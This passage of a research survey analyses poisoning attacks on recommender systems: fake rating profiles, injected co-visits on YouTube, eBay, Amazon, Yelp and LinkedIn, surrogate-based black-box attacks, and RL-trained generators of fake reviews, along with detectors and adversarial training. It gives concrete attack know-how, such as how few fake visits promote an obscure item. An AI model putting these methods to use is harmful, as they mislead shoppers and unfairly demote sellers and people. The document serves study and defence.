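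Besides prediction shift, they counted how many of the 22 targets appeared in a user's top 40, because half of all recommendation searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. These are the results for 100 fake profiles promoting the targets:

| Recommender | Attack | Prediction shift (stars) | Target films in the average top 40, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-based | Random | 0.83 | 0.57 → 10.0 |
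| User-based | Average | 1.30 | 0.57 → 11.5 |
| Item-based | Random | 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.79 |
| Item-based | Average | 0.47 | 0.24 → 0.52 |

The attacks took over more than a quarter of the average user's top 40 on the user-based system but less than one place on the item-based one, so Lam and Riedl advised operators to prefer item-based methods. A small attack was nearly as effective as a large one, and 25 average-attack profiles were enough to shift user-based predictions by 1.03 stars. On the item-based system, ranking the attacks by prediction shift gives the wrong order, because the average attack moved predictions almost seven times as far as the random attack but put fewer target films in the top 40. Unexpectedly, 100 random profiles meant to *demote* the targets made the item-based system recommend them about four times as often, which Lam and Riedl could not fully explain.

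Overall accuracy hardly changed. The mean absolute error never rose by more than 0.023 stars, though Lam and Riedl note that researchers sometimes treat improvements of that size as significant. Films with few ratings gained the most places in user-based lists, much as the obscure kettle brand was easiest to promote in the word-counting example. New films have few ratings, and many people have a reason to promote them, so Lam and Riedl suggested starting them off with ratings from critics or trusted volunteers. A long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were already shilling new films on the site, but the researchers looked hard for evidence and found none.

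The 100 fake profiles were only 1.3% as numerous as the genuine users, but they posted about a third as many ratings because each one rated all 3,404 films. Lam and Riedl acknowledge that an operator could easily spot such accounts. Mobasher's group later found that an average attack on a user-based system can succeed just as well with ratings for only a small subset of items.

### Choosing the filler items by optimisation

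Random, average and bandwagon attacks ignore how the recommender works. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, instead ask which fake profiles would do the most for the target item, given a particular recommender. If y_v is the list of ratings by fake user v, and y_vi is that user's rating of item i, the problem is to choose y_1, …, y_m so as to

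maximise HR_t

subject to ‖y_v‖₀ ≤ n + 1 and y_vi ∈ {0, 1, …, r_max}.

HR_t is the hit ratio of target item t, which Huang and colleagues calculate over all genuine users. The attacker has m fake users, and ‖y_v‖₀ is the number of items that fake user v has rated. Under the first condition, each fake user can therefore rate the target and at most n fillers. The second condition requires ratings to be whole numbers up to the maximum, with 0 for "not rated".

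Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a realistic catalogue. With 1,682 films and 30 fillers, there are more than 10⁶⁴ ways to choose the fillers for a single profile, even before choosing their star ratings. The attacker also cannot start with a poor choice and improve it in small steps, because the hit ratio stays the same until the target overtakes an item in a user's top ten, and then jumps. Checking any candidate properly also requires retraining a neural network.

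Huang and colleagues therefore replace the hit ratio with a smooth penalty. For each genuine user who has not rated the target, the penalty compares the target's predicted score with that of the lowest item in the user's top ten. If the two scores are 0.4 and 0.8, the penalty is ln (0.8 ÷ 0.4) = 0.69, and it shrinks as the target's score approaches 0.8.

They then train a surrogate they call the "poison model". It has the same structure as the real recommender and is trained on the genuine ratings plus one new fake user, who has so far rated only the target. Once it predicts well, they continue training with the penalty added to its normal objective. This moves the surrogate towards the state the attacker wants for the real recommender, while keeping its predictions for genuine users reasonable. The items the surrogate now predicts the fake user will like best become the fillers, with an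 adjustment that spreads the choices over the catalogue. The idea is that a user who fits the desired model should help to produce it when used as training data. They add the finished profile to the data and repeat the process for the next one.

The recommender under attack was NeuMF, which combines matrix factorisation with a neural network of several layers. It learned only whether a user had rated an item, not how many stars they gave. This removes the difference between a random and an average attack, because the two differ only in their stars. Huang and colleagues used two MovieLens datasets, one with 943 users and 100,000 ratings and another with 6,040 users and about a million. The third dataset, from the music site Last.fm, had 701 users after filtering. The attack size ranged from 0.5% to 5%, and each fake profile had 30 fillers. At 5%, HR@10 was as follows:

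| Dataset and target items | No attack | Random attack | Bandwagon attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, random items | 0.25% | 0.78% | 0.81% | 1.51% |
| MovieLens 100K, unpopular items | 0% | 0.25% | 0.24% | 2.06% |
| Last.fm, random items | 0.24% | 2.16% | 1.76% | 2.43% |
| Last.fm, unpopular items | 0.03% | 1.18% | 0.94% | 1.61% |
| MovieLens 1M, random items | 0.17% | 0.69% | 0.80% | 0.99% |
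| MovieLens 1M, unpopular items | 0% | 0.24% | 0.34% | 0.60% |

The optimised attack performed best in every row, but on Last.fm the random attack was close behind, and it needs no surrogate. The gains are small in absolute terms. Huang and colleagues report that their attack got unpopular Last.fm artists recommended to about 53 times more users, but this was an increase from an average of 0.2 users to 11 out of 701. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, 47 fake profiles got a randomly chosen film recommended to about 12 more users. On the larger one, 302 fake profiles added about 50 users, so a seller who paid for each account would have bought several for every additional user reached.

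Huang and colleagues then tested the attacks on a recommender protected by a fake-profile detector, using MovieLens 100K. The detector used statistics such as how far a user's ratings lie from each film's average to find suspicious accounts, then searched those accounts for films with an unusual number of top ratings. The test favoured the defender, because the researchers trained a separate detector for each attack on 300 fakes from that attack and 300 genuine users. The detectors missed at most 4% of the fakes from random and bandwagon attacks, with almost no false alarms. Against the optimised attack, they missed between 23% and 38% of the fakes and wrongly flagged about 13% of genuine users.

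At an attack size of 5%, the detector caught about 36 of the 47 fake profiles but also flagged about 120 real users, so only 23% of the flagged accounts were fake. Removing all the flagged accounts cut the target's hit ratio from 1.51% to 0.67%, still well above the 0.25% without an attack. At attack sizes of 0.5% and 1%, the optimised attack was no better than the simple ones once the detector was in place.

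### Why similar attacks reach 2% of users or 68%

Two earlier attacks treat the problem in the same way but suit other kinds of recommender, and their hit ratios are sometimes far higher.

*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) targets systems that treat ratings as a network that links each user to every item they have rated. To make recommendations for Alice, the system simulates a walk that starts from her, follows a link to an item, then another to someone who rated it, and so on. The walk is more likely to follow links with higher ratings, and at every step it has a fixed chance of jumping back to Alice. The system recommends the items that the walk visits most often. A walk that reaches one of a fake profile's filler items can continue to the fake user and from there to the target item.

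Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, attack recommenders that use matrix factorisation. They first find the 400 genuine users who most affect the target item's predicted ratings. To do this they use influence functions, which estimate, without retraining the model, how removing a rating would change its predictions. They then design the fake profiles to get the item onto those users' recommendation lists. Focusing on the 400 gave only a slightly better hit ratio than designing for all users, and in one test on Yelp data it was slightly worse.

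The table compares results for randomly chosen target items at an attack size of 5%. The two middle columns are calculated from the dataset sizes.

| Attack | Dataset | Genuine ratings per item, on average | Fake profiles | HR@10, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | MovieLens 1M | 270 | 302 | 0.17% → 0.99% |
| Huang and colleagues | MovieLens 100K | 59 | 47 | 0.25% → 1.5% |
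| Fang and colleagues, 2018 | MovieLens 100K | 59 | 47 | 0.22% → 1.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Last.fm | 23 | 35 | 0.24% → 2.4% |
| Fang and colleagues, 2018 | Amazon Instant Video | 4.5 | 254 | 0.19% → 30% |
| Fang and colleagues, 2020 | Amazon Digital Music | 5.7 | 442 | 0.17% → 60% |
| Fang and colleagues, 2020 | Yelp | 20 | 577 | 0.15% → 68% |

The attack size is 5% in every row, but in the first four rows the fake profiles give the target roughly as many ratings as an average item already has, while in the last three they give it between 29 and 77 times as many. This difference explains much more of the variation in results than the choice of recommender does. When the 2018 graph attack was run on the Yelp data for the 2020 paper, it reached 57% of users, compared with 1.7% on MovieLens. Real shops have long catalogues in which most products have few ratings, so the Amazon and Yelp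 figures are probably the better guide to how exposed an obscure product's ranking is. But in a large shop, fake accounts equal to even 1% of users would be an enormous number to create.

On these sparse datasets, an attack's design matters most when the attacker has few accounts. At an attack size of 5%, an older attack that picks its fillers at random reached 64% of Yelp users, almost as many as the influence-function attack. At 0.3%, about 35 accounts, the random attack reached 2.2% and the influence-function attack 6.4%. In the 2020 paper, adding a detector and removing the accounts it flagged also weakened small attacks proportionally more. The hit ratio on Yelp fell from 23% to 4.7% at an attack size of 0.5%, but only from 68% to 45% at 5%.

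### What each attacker has to know

All these attackers have the same write access, since they can only register accounts and post ratings. What they must know varies much more.

| Attack | About the data | About the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Overall mean and spread of ratings | Nothing |
| Average | Average rating of each filler item | Nothing |
| Bandwagon | Which items are popular | Nothing |
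| Segmented | What a group of customers likes | Nothing, though the design suits item-based systems |
| Graph-based (2018) | All ratings | That it uses random walks |
| Influence-function (2020) | All ratings, or a subset with weaker results | That it uses matrix factorisation |
| Surrogate neural network (2021) | All ratings, or about 30% of them | The general design of the network |

Wang and colleagues class both the random and the average attack as needing little knowledge of the ratings. Mobasher and colleagues think the average attack needs a lot, because it can require the average rating of every item in the catalogue. The difference between the attacks is small on a shopping site that shows each product's average rating, since an attacker can read the averages there.

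The optimised attacks need far more rating data, but Huang and colleagues argue that an attacker could collect it, since ratings on sites such as Amazon and Yelp are public. When they gave their simulated attacker only 30% of the ratings in MovieLens 1M, the hit ratio fell only slightly, from 0.99% to 0.92%. The bandwagon attack's hit ratio fell further, from 0.80% to 0.60%. However, shops also learn from clicks and purchases that outsiders never see. The experiment withheld only a random share of the ratings, so it may not show how well the attack would work for someone who lacked those other kinds of data entirely.

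There is less evidence that these attacks work when the attacker does not know the model. Huang and colleagues tested an attacker who did not know the exact architecture by changing the number of layers in the real network. The attack worked about as well as before on MovieLens 100K, but the attacker still knew the model family and had all the training data. In a harder test, fake profiles from the 2018 graph attack still raised the target item's hit ratio on a matrix-factorisation system.

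Newer attacks need less information. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that generates fake profiles with a diffusion model, a type of model better known for producing images. The attack used a quarter of the user–item records and no information about the recommender. At an attack size of 1%, it still placed unpopular items in more top-50 lists than five earlier attacks did on all five recommenders tested, though usually by a margin of less than 25%.

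## Attacks tested on live websites

The attacks in the previous section ran on copies of rating data, usually against recommenders the researchers had trained themselves. A live website also has bot filters, sponsored results and ranking rules that outsiders don't know, so an attack that succeeds on a copy could fail there. Tests on live sites are rare, and the most relevant one used fake visits instead of fake reviews.

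### How fake visits change an "also viewed" list

Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked recommendation lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A site can build these lists from *co-visitations*, which are records of the same visitor viewing two items, for example in one browser session. The attacker's program visits the target item together with another item, the *anchor*, until the target appears in the anchor's list.

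YouTube's engineers had published a formula for the similarity of two videos:

similarity of A and B = co-visits of A and B ÷ (visits to A × visits to B)

The list beside a video shows the videos most similar to it. Visits to that video affect all candidate videos equally, so a candidate's place in the list depends on the share of its own visits that came from people who also watched that video.

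Suppose the last video on the list has 5,000 visits, of which 300 are co-visits with the anchor, a share of 6%. A target with 200 visits, none of them shared, overtakes it after 13 fake co-visits (13 ÷ 213 = 6.1%), while a target with 2,000 visits needs 128. Obscure items take fewer fake visits to promote here too, although YouTube left out videos below a minimum number of views, so a target under that minimum might need extra visits to qualify. Each fake visit paired with one anchor also lowers the target's share with every other anchor, which Yang and colleagues leave out of their calculation.

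Demoting an item takes more work than promoting one. The attacker can't delete genuine co-visits, so the program has to raise several other items above the target until the target drops off the list.

### Three weeks on five websites

Yang and colleagues ran the attack from a single server and disguised its location with a service that cost about $10 a month. They spent about a week estimating information the sites didn't show, then attacked for three weeks. On each site they picked 40 items at random, promoted 20 and demoted the other 20. The anchors came from the same category as the target or shared keywords with it.

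| Site | Places on the list that counted | Accounts used | Fake co-visits per 12 hours | Result for promoted items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | None mentioned | About 2,400 | On the lists of more than 200 videos, on average |
| eBay | 5 | 10 fake | 2,400 | Fewer anchors attacked than on YouTube, and a lower success rate |
| Amazon | 4 | None mentioned | 3,000 | Reached some lists, no average stated |
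| Yelp | 3 | Several fake | 3,000 | On the lists of more than 20 restaurants, on average |
| LinkedIn | Not stated | 5 real | Not stated | On about 15 more lists, on average |

At the full rate, 2,400 co-visits every 12 hours comes to about 100,000 in three weeks, and 3,000 comes to about 126,000. It is unclear whether these limits applied to each target or to all 40 together, so it is hard to work out how many co-visits it takes to promote one item.

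The researchers state a success rate in words only for YouTube, where the attack worked on more than half of the chosen anchors for both promotion and demotion. The anchors that ended up showing a promoted video had more than 600,000 past views combined, but this total doesn't measure how many people saw the promoted video. The researchers used only anchors with 500 to 10,000 views, because more popular ones would have needed more visits than their server could produce.

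Each of the other sites limited the attack in some way. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers created accounts there. On Yelp, some entries never moved, possibly because businesses had paid for them. Amazon showed its view-based list only for products with fewer than about five recent purchases. When a product sold more, a purchase-based list replaced it, and Yang and colleagues dropped such products from their results. They didn't attack the purchase-based lists because they would have had to buy the items.

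The attacks also worked better when the attacker could see more data. YouTube displays view counts, but on the other sites the program had to estimate an item's popularity from clues such as its number of reviews, and it wasted some visits on failed attempts. In a simulation with 100,000 items, an attacker who saw only the recommendation lists achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew all the visit data. Showing popularity in bands of 2,000 visits instead of exact counts cut the effect by about 40%.

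The demotion results are weaker evidence than the promotion results. A randomly chosen video is very unlikely to appear on 200 selected lists by chance, but items often drop off such lists without any attack. Yang and colleagues counted a disappearance as a success and did not report how often comparable items disappeared on their own.

They also tested YouTube's personal recommendations, using 25 accounts of their own as the victims. The more fake co-visits they injected, the more of these accounts had the target video among their top ten recommendations. An earlier attack by Xing and colleagues (2013) also changed personal recommendations on live sites, but by inserting false entries into one victim's browsing history. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) calls this "profile pollution" and distinguishes it from poisoning.

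The lists took 24 to 48 hours to react to the fake visits. The researchers tracked the lists throughout the three weeks but didn't report what happened after the visits stopped, so it is largely unknown how long the effect lasted. The visits presumably counted for as long as each site kept them in its data.

### Precautions, and who was affected

Yang and colleagues argued that no known method could produce their results without affecting the real systems. They kept the attacks small, reported them to the companies and confirmed that the research was exempt from review by their university's ethics board. They judged the risk to users very low because the worst outcome was an odd recommendation.

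That seems fair for the people who saw the lists but less so for those on them. The targets were existing videos, products and restaurants, and half of them were chosen for demotion. On LinkedIn the items were people, drawn from about 1,200 profiles connected to the five account holders. The experiment therefore tried to make 20 people less visible on a site that many use to find work. The paper doesn't mention asking their permission or undoing the changes afterwards.

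The results are also old. Google had described a newer YouTube recommender based on deep learning in 2016, and Yang and colleagues did not know whether their attack would work on it. During the tests, none of the five sites made visitors solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated programs.

### Learning from a site's recommendations

*Reverse Attack* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) used live sites mainly as a source of information. Its simulated attacker doesn't know the recommender's algorithm or data, and infers from the public recommendations which items the site treats as similar.

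On Amazon, Airbnb and the Chinese service NetEase Music, the researchers started from a random item, recorded the similar items shown beside it, moved on to one of those and repeated the process. MovieLens bases its suggestions on a user's own ratings, so they rated films there and recorded what the site suggested. They then trained a surrogate model that gives every item a position, placing items close together if the site recommends them together.

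The test of the surrogate measured how many of a site's top ten similar items were also in the surrogate's top ten. The overlap was 97% for Airbnb listings in Manhattan, 81% for Airbnb across the United States and 74% for Amazon as a whole. The Amazon figure is surprisingly high for a sample of 50,000 items, about 0.014% of the catalogue. But the test items came from the data collected for training, and in Manhattan the number of listings was 5,000 for both collection and testing. The scores may therefore reflect how well the surrogate reproduces lists from its training data more than how well it predicts new ones.

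The attacker next works out how the surrogate's positions would have to change to bring the target items close to many others, then builds fake profiles that pair items accordingly. For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues injected these profiles into local datasets rather than the live websites. They also limited their collection of live data to four requests a minute and replaced item names with codes.

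One dataset held ratings of digital music on Amazon by 478,235 users. The results below are for a matrix-factorisation recommender. According to the paper's formula, they are the share of all top-ten places that went to the target items.

| Attack | Attack size 1% (about 4,800 fake profiles) | Attack size 5% (about 23,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Reverse Attack (black-box) | 5.2% | 43% |
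| Best white-box attack | 10% | 50% |

When the attacker learned from recommendations alone, the attack lost about half of its effect at the smaller size but little at the larger one. A further test is more relevant to sellers, few of whom could create even 4,800 accounts. In it, the simulated attacker concentrated on blues music, a subcategory with 6,772 users, and gained 5.8% of the top-ten places with ten fake profiles and 43% with a hundred.

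The study didn't use its surrogates for Amazon and Airbnb in any attack. Its simulated attacks targeted recommenders that the researchers ran themselves, with no fraud team removing the fake profiles. It is an open question whether profiles designed with the Amazon surrogate would change Amazon's own recommendation lists.

### What platforms have disclosed

The closest thing to a platform's own account comes from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site in China. In *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe a fraud they call "Ride Item's Coattails", in which fake clicks link a low-quality product to popular ones so that the site recommends it to the popular products' customers. This is fake co-visitation carried out for profit. In *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), a team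 that includes Alibaba employees, call the fraud common on Taobao and attribute it to organised groups.

Yu and colleagues' Taobao dataset contains about 3.1 million links between customers and products. Of these, 0.62% are labelled fraudulent and 3.53% legitimate, mostly by experts, and the rest are unlabelled. The labelled links aren't a random sample, so these percentages don't show how common the fraud is. Their detector reached an F1 score of 0.95 on labelled links held back for testing, and 0.72 on a second dataset from a public competition. They report only detection results, not how far the fake clicks moved any product up the rankings or whether removing them moved it back down.

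Other claims about real marketplaces have weaker evidence. Nguyen and colleagues write that Amazon and eBay suffer daily from attacks in which paid workers post fraudulent ratings. One of the three works they cite for this is Lam and Riedl's MovieLens study, which found no evidence of real shilling. It is well documented that people post such ratings, but that doesn't show that the ratings change what the recommenders learn.

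No platform appears to have published before-and-after rankings from a model poisoned by fake data. Such cases may be rare, but companies also have little reason to disclose them and might never notice a small change in one product's ranking.

### Why a visit is easier to fake than a review

Yang and colleagues showed that working recommenders at five large companies learned from fake data injected by outsiders, who in most cases had only public information. This supports an assumption behind the laboratory work, that injected data can get through a real site's filters and change what other people are shown.

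These numbers don't apply to reviews, however. A program can visit the same two pages thousands of times, on some sites without an account. A reviewer can normally post only one review per product, so 100,000 fake reviews of one item would take about 100,000 accounts. Fake reviews also have to get past moderation and need a purchase to count as verified, whereas fake visits have to look like human browsing. The lists that Yang and colleagues attacked might not use reviews at all. If they don't, the test can't show how much weight a shop gives to stars or text.

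Brokered reviews could give an attacker one advantage over fake visits, because a paid reviewer who buys a kettle and gets the money back leaves a purchase as well as a visit in the shop's records. Yang and colleagues considered such purchases too expensive to fake, but a seller who uses brokered reviews is already paying for them. If the same reviewers work for several sellers, their purchases could link products that have nothing else in common. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes an attack that uses such links deliberately. It finds an item that is easy to promote to the intended users, then puts that item and the target together in fake profiles, so that promoting one helps the other. A small number of purchases might be enough to link a product that has few genuine sales, but there seems to be no published test of this on a live shop.

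There also seems to be no published experiment in which researchers posted fake reviews on a live shop and measured the change in its recommendations. Such an experiment would mislead real customers, which is a good reason not to run it. A platform could measure the effect without showing anyone a fake review by training its ranking model with and without the fake reviews it has caught, then comparing the rankings.

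## One generated review against models that predict star ratings

Chiang and colleagues tested fake reviews on three star-rating predictors in the laboratory. They built a program that writes a review for a given product, added one of these reviews to the product's existing ones, and measured how far the predicted rating moved. DeepCoNN's predictions moved the most, by an average of 0.23 to 0.43 stars depending on the dataset. The other two models' predictions mostly moved by less than 0.1 stars.

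The fake review went into the review store after the predictors had finished training, and nobody retrained them, so the main result isn't data poisoning. Two later attacks, R-Trojan and RAGAN (*Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, 2025), instead put fake profiles with written reviews into the training data.

### From stored reviews to a predicted rating

DeepCoNN reduces the user's reviews and the item's reviews to the strongest response of each filter. After another layer has condensed these responses, Zheng and colleagues combine the resulting numbers, z₁, z₂ and so on, in a formula called a factorisation machine:

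rating = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ zᵢzⱼ

The last sum runs over pairs of numbers, so the prediction can depend on how well a user and an item match. For example, slow service can lower a restaurant's predicted rating more for a user who often complains about waiting. The middle sum treats each number separately. If a fake review raises one of the item's numbers, and that number has a positive weight, the middle sum increases the prediction for every user.

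*Reviews Meet Graphs* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced RMG, a model that describes each user and item in two ways. It builds the text description by combining words, sentences and reviews, giving more weight to the informative ones. It builds the graph description from the record of who reviewed what, using ID embeddings, which are numbers learned for each user and item. RMG predicts a rating by adding two match scores, one for the user's and item's text descriptions and one for their graph descriptions. A fake review mainly changes the item's text description. It also adds an unknown account to the item's part of the graph, and Chiang and colleagues gave that account a random embedding.

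The third predictor, NRCMA, comes from *Review-Aware Neural Recommendation with Cross-Modality Mutual Attention* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2021). It processes the user's reviews and the item's reviews in two separate but linked networks. It uses both ratings and text to pick out informative words and reviews. Like RMG, it uses ID embeddings.

A single extreme review affects these designs very differently. Suppose a product has 20 genuine reviews, and a filter that responds to praise gives them an average score of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.7. Adding a fake review that scores 1.0 raises the combined score from 0.7 to 1.0 in a model that keeps the maximum, but only from 0.30 to 0.33 in one that weights all reviews equally. RMG weights reviews unequally, but its formula prevents any review from counting more than about 7.4 times as much as another. A fake review could therefore get at most 27% of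 the total weight when added to 20 genuine reviews, and at most 7% when added to 100.

Keeping the maximum makes the number of genuine reviews irrelevant only if the model reads every review. In *Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), DeepCoNN received a sample of at most ten reviews per item. If an item had 199 genuine reviews and one fake, a random sample of ten would include the fake 5% of the time.

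### How the generator learned to write

Chiang and colleagues started with BART, a small pre-trained language model. They first taught it to write ordinary reviews by giving it all but one of an item's reviews and training it to produce the missing one. Then they used reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high reward. The reward had three parts with equal weight:

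reward = prediction shift + 1 ÷ perplexity + relevance

The researchers measured the prediction shift with the draft in the store. *Perplexity* measures how poorly another language model, which the researchers had adapted to reviews, predicts a text. A perplexity of 7 means that the model was on average as uncertain about the next word as if there were seven equally likely options. *Relevance* is the average word overlap between the draft and the item's genuine reviews, and it rewards the generator for writing about the right product.

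At each step the generator wrote two drafts, one by choosing words at random according to their probabilities and one by always taking the most likely word. If the random draft earned the higher reward, training made its wording more likely. The full version of the generator also had the separate training goal of covering the same product aspects, such as price or sturdiness, as the most similar genuine review.

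The attacker needs to post only one review per target but has to query the predictor many times. If 1,000 users on a site haven't rated the item, scoring the two drafts from a single step takes 2,000 predictions. Against a real shop, the attacker would have to train a surrogate model and query that instead. Chiang and colleagues don't report whether a review written against one predictor also works on another.

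### The shifts, and two claims about them

The researchers used Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and office products, as well as Yelp reviews. They trained the predictors on 80% of each dataset and attacked 500 items from the test portion.

They compared the generator with three simpler attacks. "Copycat" adds a copy of one of the item's own five-star reviews. TextBugger and HotFlip start from the same kind of copy and alter it slightly. HotFlip picks replacement words using the predictor's internal gradients, so it has more access than the generator. These are the average shifts in stars:

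| Predictor | Attack | Musical instruments | Video games | Office products | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoNN | Copycat | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| DeepCoNN | HotFlip | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| DeepCoNN | Full generator | 0.363 | 0.431 | 0.290 | 0.228 |
| NRCMA | Copycat | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.033 |
| NRCMA | HotFlip | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| NRCMA | Full generator | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.052 | 0.087 |
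| RMG | Copycat | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| RMG | HotFlip | 0.055 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| RMG | Full generator | 0.091 | 0.192 | 0.037 | 0.079 |

The generator did best in every comparison, but Chiang and colleagues overstate its lead over TextBugger. They write that it shifted DeepCoNN's predictions at least 15 times as far as TextBugger did. This is true on the three Amazon datasets, but on Yelp the generator shifted them by 0.228 and TextBugger by 0.022, a ratio of about 10.

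They also write that the generator beat every simpler attack by at least 40.5% on Amazon and 82.6% on Yelp, but no single version achieves both figures. The Amazon figure comes from the full generator, whose smallest margin on Yelp was 67%. The Yelp figure comes from a version without the aspect training, which moved NRCMA's predictions by 0.095 stars, compared with 0.052 for HotFlip. That version's smallest margin on Amazon was only 24%. All these margins are tiny when measured in stars. The 40.5% is the difference between 0.052 and 0.037.

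Copycat is a weak stand-in for an ordinary paid review, especially against DeepCoNN. It copies a review already in the store, so the original has already triggered every filter response the copy could. Adding the copy should change almost nothing, and the small shifts may come from where two reviews join or from text that a length limit had previously cut off. A new five-star review from a broker's customer could contain stronger praise than any existing review. The experiment doesn't measure how far such a review would move DeepCoNN, so it can't show how much of the 0.363 stars required a specially trained generator.

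Chiang and colleagues measured neither hit ratio nor NDCG, so it is also unclear how many more people would have seen the products. DeepCoNN's typical error on musical instruments was about 0.93 stars (the square root of its mean squared error, 0.868), more than twice the shift caused by the attack. But the attack could still change the ranking, because it raises one item's predicted ratings on average, while the model's ordinary errors go in both directions.

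### Why DeepCoNN moved furthest

Chiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the ID embeddings. NRCMA and RMG base part of each prediction on these embeddings, which a new review doesn't change, while DeepCoNN uses only the review text.

Independent experiments support this explanation. In *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?*, Sachdeva and McAuley (2020) blanked out a growing share of reviews and retrained several predictors each time. DeepCoNN's accuracy fell sharply. A version of DeepCoNN that processed the text in the same way, but added one number per user for how generous they are and one per item for how well liked it is, was relatively unaffected. When Tan and colleagues shuffled review texts among users and items, DeepCoNN's accuracy generally got worse, but the accuracy of RGCL, a predictor that combines reviews with a graph, hardly changed. RGCL is one of the embedding-only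 predictors that Chiang and colleagues left out.

But Copycat, TextBugger and HotFlip all moved NRCMA further than DeepCoNN on every dataset, so embeddings can't be the whole explanation. Keeping only the maximum would produce this pattern, because it makes DeepCoNN almost insensitive to repeated praise and very sensitive to praise stronger than anything in the store.

The usual way of training DeepCoNN may add to the problem. During training, the item's merged text normally includes the review whose rating the network is learning to predict, so the network can learn to rely on that review. Catherine and Cohen (2017) found in *TransNets* that DeepCoNN's mean squared error on one dataset was 1.21 when the test input included the user's own review of the item and 1.89 when it didn't. A real recommender never has that review, because the user hasn't tried the product yet. If Chiang and colleagues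 trained DeepCoNN in the usual way, a fake review full of strong praise might act as the missing review for every user.

A shop would have little reason to choose DeepCoNN today. Sachdeva and McAuley found that it had a higher error in 13 of 14 tests than a formula that ignores reviews and adds a user adjustment and an item adjustment to the overall average. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment on musical instruments, NRCMA was slightly more accurate than DeepCoNN, and its predictions moved 77% less under attack. The shifts of under 0.1 stars are therefore probably more relevant to a working system than the 0.363-star shift.

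### What it costs to sound like a customer

Chiang and colleagues also trained generators with parts of the reward removed. The table gives their results against DeepCoNN on musical instruments, where genuine reviews have an average perplexity of 6.9. The last column is the sum of the three parts of the reward, calculated from the averages.

| Rewarded for | Shift (stars) | Perplexity | Relevance | Sum of all three rewards |
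|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 0.670 | 150 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Shift and fluency | 0.619 | 6.9 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Shift, fluency and relevance | 0.391 | 8.3 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The generator trained only for shift produced strings of words such as "perfect" and "love", which any moderator would notice. Making the text read like a review reduced the shift by only 0.05 stars. Most of the drop in shift came from adding the relevance reward, which stopped the generator from writing much the same enthusiastic review for every product.

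The last column shows that this trade-off may be avoidable. The generator trained on two of the rewards scored better on all three combined than the generator trained on all three. Reinforcement learning evidently reached a poor solution when it used all three, so a better-trained generator might be both stronger and more plausible.

In other tests, requiring the generator to write fluently weakened the attack. Against DeepCoNN on Yelp, the shift in the predicted rating fell from 1.222 stars to 0.207. Against NRCMA on musical instruments, it fell from 0.157 to 0.048.

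The perplexity scores also favor the generator, because it was trained to improve what they measure. In a separate check, 53 people recruited at a university rated the full generator's reviews 4.03 out of 5 for fluency, almost the same as the copied genuine ones (4.00), and higher for informativeness (3.98 against 3.47). They were not asked whether the reviews looked fake.

The researchers also tried a detector built to recognise text from GPT-2, an early language model. It classed only 16.8% of the full generator's reviews against DeepCoNN as human-written, compared with 45% of those against NRCMA and 42% of those against RMG. The reviews that changed a model's predictions most were also the easiest to flag, which counts against the paper's suggestion that its fakes may be hard to detect. But the detector classed only 68.6% of genuine reviews as human-written. If 100 of 10,000 reviews were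 fakes like those used against DeepCoNN, it would flag about 83 of them along with about 3,100 genuine ones.

### Training the predictors on the attacks

Chiang and colleagues defend the model with *adversarial training*, in which a developer adds attacks to the training data and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. Recommender researchers usually do this by making small changes to the user and item embeddings, as in *Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024). Chiang and colleagues instead generated a fake review for each item in the training set, added it to that item's reviews, and trained the model to predict the genuine ratings despite it. This is the only part of the study in which generated reviews affect what a model learns, and it makes the model harder to manipulate.

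Training on any one type of generated review reduced the shift that every generator caused on musical instruments. The reduction was at least 51% for DeepCoNN, 96% for NRCMA and 60% for RMG. The mean squared error hardly changed. For DeepCoNN, it was 0.868 before this training and between 0.866 and 0.868 afterwards.

The smallest reduction matters most, because an attacker who adapts can switch to whichever attack the training weakened least. After DeepCoNN was trained on the fluent reviews, the crude strings of praise still shifted its predictions by 0.326 stars. After training on the crude reviews instead, no attack shifted predictions by more than 0.004 stars on musical instruments or 0.03 on Yelp. An operator who can train on only one type should therefore choose the crudest. Operators could presumably also train on a mix of all the types, though Chiang and colleagues didn't test one.

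A determined attacker would train a new generator against the defended predictor. Chiang and colleagues don't report this test, so the near-zero shifts show only that the predictor resists the kinds of text it was trained to resist. A new generator would probably recover some of the effect on DeepCoNN, because the model's predictions still depend entirely on text and a single strong response can still replace all the others. The fake reviews used in training were also all positive, so the defence might not help against a fake complaint about a rival's product.

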